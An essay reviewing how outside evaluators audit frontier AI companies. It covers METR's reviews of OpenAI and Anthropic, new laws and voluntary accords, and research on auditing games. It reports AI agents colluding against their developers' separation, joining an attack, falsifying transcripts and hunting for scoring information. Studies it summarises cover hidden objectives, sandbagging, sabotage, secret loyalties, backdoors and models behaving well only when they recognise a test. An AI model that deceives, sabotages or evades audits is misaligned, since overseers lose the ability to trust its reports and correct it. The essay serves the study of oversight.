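A fixed-length review is easier to plan, but it ends on the agreed date even if the evaluators have just found something worrying. Its conclusions also go out of date as the company changes its models and tools. A permanent team avoids both problems and can check that fixes still work months later. However, evaluators who share an office with the same people for years may become reluctant to criticise them. Rotating the team would help, but each newcomer would have to learn the company's systems, and few people are qualified. Charnock et al. suggest that the evaluators' colleagues who work elsewhere could review the team's findings instead.

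A developer that chooses when reviews happen can invite evaluators when it expects a good result. Surprise visits, which food and nuclear inspectors use, would prevent this. Surprise visits are harder to arrange at an AI company, where visitors first need vetting, laptops and supervised access. A permanent team would need them less because it would see ordinary working days.

Publication is the most contentious choice. Charnock and colleagues discuss an exit clause that would let a developer block the findings and publish only the purpose and dates of the review. This might persuade more companies to take part, but readers would mainly see the reports that developers found tolerable. The paper's final recommendations sensibly give evaluators control over their reports.

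A court could also demand an evaluator's findings, as a US federal court did when it made the bank Capital One hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. While reviews remain voluntary, a company that invites evaluators takes on a risk that its less open competitors avoid.

### Commitments and what has followed

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to host a permanent team of outside evaluators with desks, company laptops and permissions like those of internal risk staff. Under his proposal, the company could redact material that was commercially sensitive, legally privileged, confidential to others or a security risk, but it could not redact a finding just because it was unfavourable. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised to give evaluators employee-like access too. Charnock and colleagues report that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella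 of Microsoft expressed general support without making the same promise.

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started receiving this access and would publish its results. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic said that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. At OpenAI, METR has investigated the Hugging Face incident and tested the monitoring of internal agents.

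### METR's reviews of four companies and of OpenAI

METR's work in 2026 shows how much the terms of access can vary, even for a single evaluator.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, assessed the risks from misaligned agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies answered METR's detailed questionnaire and supplied non-public information. METR did not need their approval to publish the report. It found that the companies differed in how thoroughly they tracked their internal use of computing power. The public version leaves out some supporting context without marking every omission, though METR said it had noted any missing information that was important to its conclusions.

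For the OpenAI incident, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a deeper but much narrower review. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. METR and OpenAI had agreed on seven questions, such as which models took part, what instructions they had and whether they tried to conceal their actions. OpenAI requested the question of whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The agreement did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach extended, or whether the company's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate. METR could therefore explain what the agents had done but not judge how OpenAI had handled the incident.

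The investigators could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and closed to its own researchers too. They also had to request records instead of collecting them directly from OpenAI's systems. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected, for a planned two-day visit. When they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back and gave them a broader set of 1,196.

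To check whether this set of transcripts was complete, the investigators randomly sampled 100 of the agents' messages and looked for the transcript behind each one. They concluded that the agents in their data had produced well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. This check is much better than accepting the company's assurance, although OpenAI also supplied the messages they sampled from.

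Three people could not read more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same OpenAI model as some of the agents under investigation, and made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. The transcripts were not entirely reliable either, because the agents under investigation had falsified parts of roughly 7 per cent of them. The falsifications METR found were only small tests, and it saw no sign that they had changed the overall picture.

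METR concluded that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to be looking for information about how the test would be scored.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations in the public report, so METR paraphrased others. METR said the public report identified any cuts important to its conclusions.

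### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models was low. METR reviewed two sections of it on very different terms.

In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it. It cut nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions, but the veto meant that this was not an audit in the strict sense.

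The reviewers' best guess was that the risk from misalignment was indeed low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

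METR had far more access for its November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test results, computing, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

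METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say whether they depended on redacted material. It also listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

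These disclosures show readers how much they are taking on trust but do not let them check the conclusion. That matters because METR said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Even the public measurements can be disputed. Anthropic's index of test results showed progress 1.9 times as fast as before, but the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

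Outsiders have little else to compare the estimate with. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) found it consistent with what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying and with the progress visible from outside. But the companies' statements are hardly independent confirmation, and outsiders cannot tell from visible progress how much of the speed-up came from AI.

A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. In an amended securities filing five days later, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected of future models and its overall rate of progress.

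The review also shows why an outsider should read both versions of a company's report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public version said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic considered more likely too high than too low, though it found a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement was defensible, but readers could easily have taken it to mean a much smaller speed-up.

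### How independent METR is

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has no authority that the company cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges thinks that accounting rules would require many of METR's people to withdraw from such work.

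METR did not take payment from OpenAI or Anthropic for these reviews, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. It did accept free credits for their models, worth about $400,000 in the OpenAI investigation, but it used them to do the work, so they are less of a temptation than a fee would be. Its need for access is a bigger problem, because an evaluator that depends on invitations has much the same reason to be lenient as an auditor who hopes for another contract.

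METR acknowledged in a footnote to the OpenAI report that this affects its work. It said that it relies on strong working relationships with companies and had worried about discouraging them from inviting outside investigators. These concerns influenced its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though METR stood by its substantive conclusions. Few auditors are so candid, but readers still cannot tell how the report would have differed without those concerns.

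METR does publish unwelcome findings. In May, METR (2026) concluded that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied partly on a staff survey, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, its questions and Anthropic's interpretation of the answers. Together with the critical review in October, this is reasonable evidence that METR doesn't simply endorse what it reads. It does not answer Gyges's point about authority, because Anthropic could end METR's access. The US nuclear regulator, by contrast, keeps at least two resident inspectors at every power plant, and the plant's owner cannot send them away.

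Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR employees who investigated OpenAI, raises a different objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), written in a personal capacity. Cotra worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies rarely make standardised claims about risk that someone could clearly confirm or refute, and there are no settled ways to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. Anthropic's August report, for example, claims that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", but auditors have no agreed test for that. Cotra wants companies to make the evidence public so that other researchers can help develop standards, whereas the November redactions withheld some of it.

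### What laws and agreements require

Illinois has gone furthest in making outside review compulsory. Its law SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year, starting in 2028, to audit their compliance with the law's safety requirements. The auditor must have access to unredacted material, which puts it in a stronger position than an evaluator who relies on invitations. But the developer still chooses the auditor. It also writes the safety framework that the law requires it to publish, so a developer that commits to little will find it easier to comply.

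California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Developers can do these assessments themselves, so the law does not guarantee that an outsider has checked them.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models. The code doesn't define what access is "appropriate" for this testing. It also requires external testing only of models, so a company could probably comply without letting anyone examine how it monitors its internal agents or decides when to use a new model.

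The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors could start work a month before they have common standards to audit against. Anthropic says the pledge is to work with independent "auditors or evaluators", which could mean anything from a full audit to a short test of one model.

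Congress has not yet made any of this compulsory. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three main proposals, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while the MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, although most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

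## Whether audits give trustworthy results

Lawmakers who require audits assume the results will be worth having. Researchers can test this assumption by asking whether auditors find known faults, whether different auditors reach the same result, whether the audited company can influence the evidence, and whether anything changes after the audit. They have done a fair amount of research on whether auditors find deliberately planted faults, but very little on whether auditors agree with each other.

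### Searching for planted faults

In a real audit, nobody has a complete list of the faults, so nobody can count the ones the auditor missed. Researchers avoid this problem with auditing games, in which they plant a fault in a model and ask people who don't know what the fault is to investigate.

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the best-known auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to give the answers it predicted the scoring system used in training would rate highly, even where that system was wrong. Three of the four teams that investigated the model discovered this hidden goal. The fourth, which had neither the weights nor the training data, did not. The result supports giving auditors deeper access, but only one team worked without it, and that team may have been unlucky.

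People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but AI agents can start afresh each time. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent solved the same game in 13 per cent of attempts. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the rate rose to 42 per cent. Tools for interpreting the model's activations and for searching its training data were key to winning. Anthropic had also used the game to develop the agents, which may have inflated both figures.

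A larger set of games makes internal access look less valuable. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) took 14 behaviours, such as constant flattery or a quiet preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained each into a model in four ways. This gave 56 models, all of which were also trained not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. A run counted as a success if any of the agent's ten guesses was right.

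| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Summaries of another automated auditor's conversations | 30.9% |
| A second AI model that wrote many varied prompts (three versions) | 51.6% to 58.0% |
| A tool that alters the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools needed no access to the model's internals, though they needed more control over its input than a public chatbot usually allows. On one group of models that were easier to audit, tools that used activations raised the auditing agent's success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models trained more thoroughly not to confess, those tools made the agent perform slightly worse. The agent, a small model named Claude Haiku 4.5, often failed to use a helpful tool or to draw the right conclusion from its output. A more capable auditor might get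 more out of the same access.

Even with the best of these success rates, a clean report leaves a lot of doubt. Suppose 200 of 1,000 models have a hidden behaviour, and an auditor finds it in 58 per cent of them and never flags a model that lacks it. The auditor catches 116 and misses 84, so 9.5 per cent of the 884 models with a clean report still have the behaviour.

Real auditors have wrongly accused harmless models. In Taylor, Black and colleagues' *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), two of five models were sandbagging, which means hiding abilities during tests. After 160 person-hours without permission to train the models, the auditors had classified only one correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three harmless models. After another 80 hours, in which they could train the models, they classified two correctly, compared with an average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin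 for each model.

Still, training on a single worked example of a correct answer restored the full performance of every sandbagging model, so a developer could use this method to remove sandbagging. But it sometimes improved harmless models too, so an improvement doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. The game was also deliberately hard, with one small team of auditors facing opponents who had built the models to fool them.

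Auditors do much better when a model makes no effort to hide. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a light version of the audit that Anthropic runs on its own models before release. Three of the five models sabotaged work for the company, for example by deleting data. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a researcher with two hours to examine the results classified all five models correctly. The automated auditor's own report and scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs, because averaging over thousands of transcripts obscured the damning examples it had flagged in individual ones.

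In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) gave a model a secret loyalty to one politician, which showed only in narrow circumstances. Fixed sets of queries never exposed the loyalty unless the auditor already knew which politician to ask about. A check of the training data, however, picked out suspicious examples.

### An easier target: clinical prediction models

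Faults are easier to find in models that predict a single number. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained models to predict death or disability after a stroke. They planted one flaw in each of 24 models, such as understating the risk for one group of patients, and included eight models with no planted flaw. The AI model GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times using only queries. It found the flaw in 69 of the 72 audits of flawed models.

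An ordinary program written for the purpose found all 24 flaws. Both the program and the AI model had help, because the programmers knew which three kinds of flaw to look for and the AI model's instructions named them. The flaws were also large, and the only one the AI model missed was the smallest of its kind. Liu and Yang tested access to the weights on two models and found that it made almost no difference, much as Goyal and colleagues had found for fairness gaps.

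The AI auditor's weakness was false alarms. Liu and Yang could check 1,089 of the problems it reported, and 60 per cent of those reports failed a test the researchers had fixed in advance. Most of the failed reports described something real but small. About 15 per cent of the 1,089 reports described something the researchers could not find in the model. When it audited clean models, the AI auditor reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs.

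In 68 of the 69 successful runs, its report listed the planted flaw first. A person who checked only the first item would therefore have caught nearly every flaw in those runs, and could have tested each claim with a few more queries. They would also have spent time checking most of the clean models.

Across all these games, auditors did best when they knew what kind of fault to expect and the model wasn't hiding it. None of the games covered an audit of a whole company.

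### Whether two auditors get the same answer

Brundage and colleagues define inter-rater reliability as how far different auditors reach the same conclusions from the same evidence. There is little direct evidence on this. One obstacle is that auditors rarely follow a common method. Davis and colleagues found that the audits in their review were procedurally regular individually but not as a whole, and that over half of the documents didn't specify who the auditor should be. In New York, the city and the State Comptroller reached very different results from the same hiring audits, but the city had not followed its own procedure.

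The closest thing to a fair comparison comes from the government AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea, which tested whether AI agents leak private information during office work (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*). The institutes agreed on 12 scenarios, the scoring criteria, the three models to test and the AI model that would do the scoring. Each institute then built its own test system and ran every scenario ten times per model. The table shows how often each model met every criterion for doing the task correctly in the six scenarios that Singapore designed.

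| Model | Singapore's test | South Korea's test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 38.3% | 41.7% |
| B | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| C | 50.0% | 43.3% |

Model B came first in one test and last in the other. Each figure comes from 60 runs, so chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 23 points. The two institutes agreed much more closely on Model B's safety: it met every safety criterion in 100 per cent of Singapore's runs and 98.3 per cent of South Korea's. An auditor would have reached the same verdict with either test on whether Model B leaks data, but the verdict on whether it does its job might have depended on the test.

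This test covered only measurement, because neither institute had to pass or fail a model. Auditors must also judge the evidence, and their judgements differ even when the evidence is identical. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) had three AI models from different companies check the same 300 solutions to science problems for answers reached by a shortcut instead of proper reasoning. Two of the models flagged about 26 per cent of the solutions, and the third flagged 46 per cent. All three flagged the same 22 per cent.

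Auditors also notice different flaws. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), 25 auditors received the full records of research projects, some of which contained deliberate flaws. An average audit identified 21.9 per cent of the flaws, counting a partly correct diagnosis as half. Taking the better of two audits for each flaw raised this to 33.9 per cent, and pooling all the audits of each project (three to six) raised it to 47 per cent. A second auditor is therefore worth having if someone can tell which diagnoses are right.

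Agreement can mislead too. In one project, all five auditors at least partly identified the same serious flaw, and all five missed two others. Ghanem and Al-Bander borrow a formula from survey statistics to show how little several similar auditors may add:

number of independent opinions = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If the correlation between auditors' mistakes is 0.5, three auditors are worth 1.5 independent ones, and no number of auditors is worth more than two. Correlated mistakes are the biggest problem for AI auditors built on the same model, or on the model under audit, as when METR used an OpenAI model to study the behaviour of OpenAI's agents. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite research in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth roughly two independent votes.

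### How much the result depends on the test

Two auditors may also disagree because small choices in a test change the score. In *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), government institutes from several countries varied these choices on purpose. They had two AI agents attempt each of 79 cybersecurity puzzles repeatedly. For 57 per cent of the puzzles, one agent succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. The other agent was inconsistent in the same way on 49 per cent. An auditor who let each agent try only once would have got the wrong idea about many individual puzzles.

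Average scores were steadier. Rewording the instructions lowered one agent's average from 56.5 to 50.8 per cent and the other's from 67.5 to 62.0. In a statistical analysis of several such choices, most had little effect, and the choice of puzzle set mattered most. Giving the agents up to about five attempts at each puzzle reduced the uncertainty, but more attempts hardly helped. An auditor with a limited budget should therefore probably spend it on a wider range of tasks.

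The choice of metric can matter more than any of this. If an agent solves a puzzle with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

An agent with a 30 per cent chance of succeeding on each attempt has a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten. The lower figure is more useful to a buyer who wants a reliable assistant, and the higher one to an auditor worried about a criminal who has time to keep trying.

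The kind of task also affects the results. According to the UK AI Security Institute, the better of two agents in the exercise behaved safely in at most about 57 per cent of tasks in any language. In an earlier exercise with ordinary conversations, the highest pass rates were about 99 per cent. The two exercises used different models and topics, so the comparison is rough, but it is a good reason not to apply a verdict on a chatbot to an agent built on the same model.

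### Evidence that the company controls

A company can influence an audit without pressuring the auditor, because it usually supplies the evidence. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade evidence by who could have tampered with it. The system's own account of its actions is the weakest, followed by logs that the company controls. Better evidence comes from records that nobody can change once an outside witness has a cryptographic fingerprint of them. The best comes from methods that also prevent fabrication before that point, such as secure hardware. They add that even white-box access is not enough if someone could have altered the material before the auditor saw it.

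An experiment by Shenoy and colleagues shows how hard it is to spot misleading evidence by reading it carefully. A researcher carried out ten AI safety projects honestly, then produced 12 misleading versions designed to reach a wrong conclusion. Auditors had 90 minutes per project, could use AI and run experiments, and estimated the probability that each project was misleading. Their median estimate was 54 per cent for misleading projects and 40 per cent for honest ones. The estimates distinguished the two groups with an AUROC of 0.59, which was not clearly better than chance. Auditors fully identified a given flaw only 17 per cent of the time.

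If the auditors had accused every project they rated at 54 per cent or more, they would have caught 51 per cent of the misleading ones and wrongly accused 31 per cent of the honest ones. This threshold would be useless where deception is rare. If 100 projects in 10,000 were misleading, the auditors would catch 51 of them and accuse 3,069 honest ones, so fewer than 2 per cent of their accusations would be right.

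The best AI auditors scored higher, with an AUROC of about 0.74, but the experiment was too small to rule out chance. It also unusually favoured the deceiver, who already knew the honest result. A company audit may last months rather than the experiment's 90 minutes, but the auditor also has far more to read. The experiment was about AI systems that might sabotage research, but an auditor who relies on a developer's internal test reports faces much the same problem.

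Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that whoever trains a classifier can hide a fault that no auditor with realistic computing power could find by querying it. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions. It applies to a skilled developer determined to deceive, while most faults that auditors look for are accidents.

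### Systems that change after the audit

The result of an honest audit can also go out of date. Upstart replaced its credit model before its monitor had finished analysing the old one, and developers of language models often update their products. Even a small update can have a large effect, since a small amount of fine-tuning can undo a model's safety training.

Brundage and colleagues describe "live certification", in which a certificate stays valid only while the assumptions behind it hold. After a material change, it would automatically drop to a lower level or go to a reviewer. This is sensible, but the company usually knows about a change before anyone else, and an auditor who relies on the company to report changes must again trust its word. A cryptographic check that customers are using the audited model would detect a change to the model, but would not determine whether the change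 mattered.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, even if its developer is honest. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) argues that sufficiently capable models can recognise an attack by testers and hold back bad behaviour, so finding no failures is no longer strong evidence of safety. Baek and colleagues saw signs that agents in their office scenarios recognised they were in a simulation. In Anthropic's blind test, one saboteur's written reasoning questioned whether a request was real and included the point that behaving well in a test might lead to more freedom later. The auditors knew this because they could read that reasoning.

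*When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* proposes that auditors train a classifier on the model's internal activations to tell tests from ordinary use. As with the classifier for users' politics, success would show that the model has this information, but not that it acts on it. Where the company and the law allow it, auditors can also compare test results with records of ordinary use. A model that behaves well only in tests should look worse in those records.

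Treutlein and colleagues did not train their saboteur models to recognise tests or hide their intentions. They say that models that did either might behave well throughout an audit and still cause damage in real use. Their audit's perfect score therefore doesn't show how well it would do against a model that was trying to pass.

### Whether companies fix what auditors find

The classic evidence that audits change products comes from face analysis. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' software for classifying faces as male or female, and named the companies. They used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test and added two more companies. The table gives the error rates for darker-skinned women, for whom the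 products did worst.

| Company | Named in the first audit? | Error rate in 2017 | Error rate in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies improved a great deal in little more than a year, and the other two, Amazon and Kairos, had much higher error rates than any of them. Public naming probably caused much of the improvement. But nobody knows how Amazon and Kairos would have scored in 2017, so they may also have improved. Five companies are also too few to rule out other explanations. And because the second audit used the same photographs as the first, some of the improvement may not carry over to other faces.

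In *AI auditing: The Broken Bus on the Road to AI Accountability* (2024), Abeba Birhane and colleagues reviewed audits by regulators, journalists, academics, law firms, consultancies and campaign groups. They found that only some led to the accountability people wanted, and that success depended on the audit's design, methods and institutional setting.

Audits in other fields also suggest that an audit is most likely to change something when it measures a specific fault that the company can repair, and when a regulator, a customer or the press will notice if the company doesn't. The maker of the biased health-cost algorithm worked with the researchers on a fix. Gujarat's plants cut pollution mainly where the regulator punished it. Under New York's hiring law, an employer can publish a very poor impact ratio and change nothing. These are only a handful of cases, and people are more likely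 to write about audits that worked.

### Whether the public trusts the right systems

Most people will never read an audit report, but they may see a label on a product. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski et al., 2023) tested such labels with 12 interviews and a survey of 302 people. Labels made people more willing to trust and use AI, especially where the stakes were high. But *In Seal We Trust?* (Wischnewski et al., 2024) found in an experiment that seals generally had no effect on trust, except among people who already trusted the organisation that issued them.

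Both studies measured whether a label raises trust, not whether that trust is deserved. To test whether it is deserved, researchers would have to show people labels from strict and lax auditors, on good and bad systems, and see whether people trust the good systems more. If they don't, a company with a poor product has a strong incentive to choose a lax auditor.

In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009), Benjamin Edelman compared websites' privacy seals with independent data on the sites' safety. Sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. A rival, BBBOnline, had somewhat stricter requirements, and its seal appeared to be a better guide.
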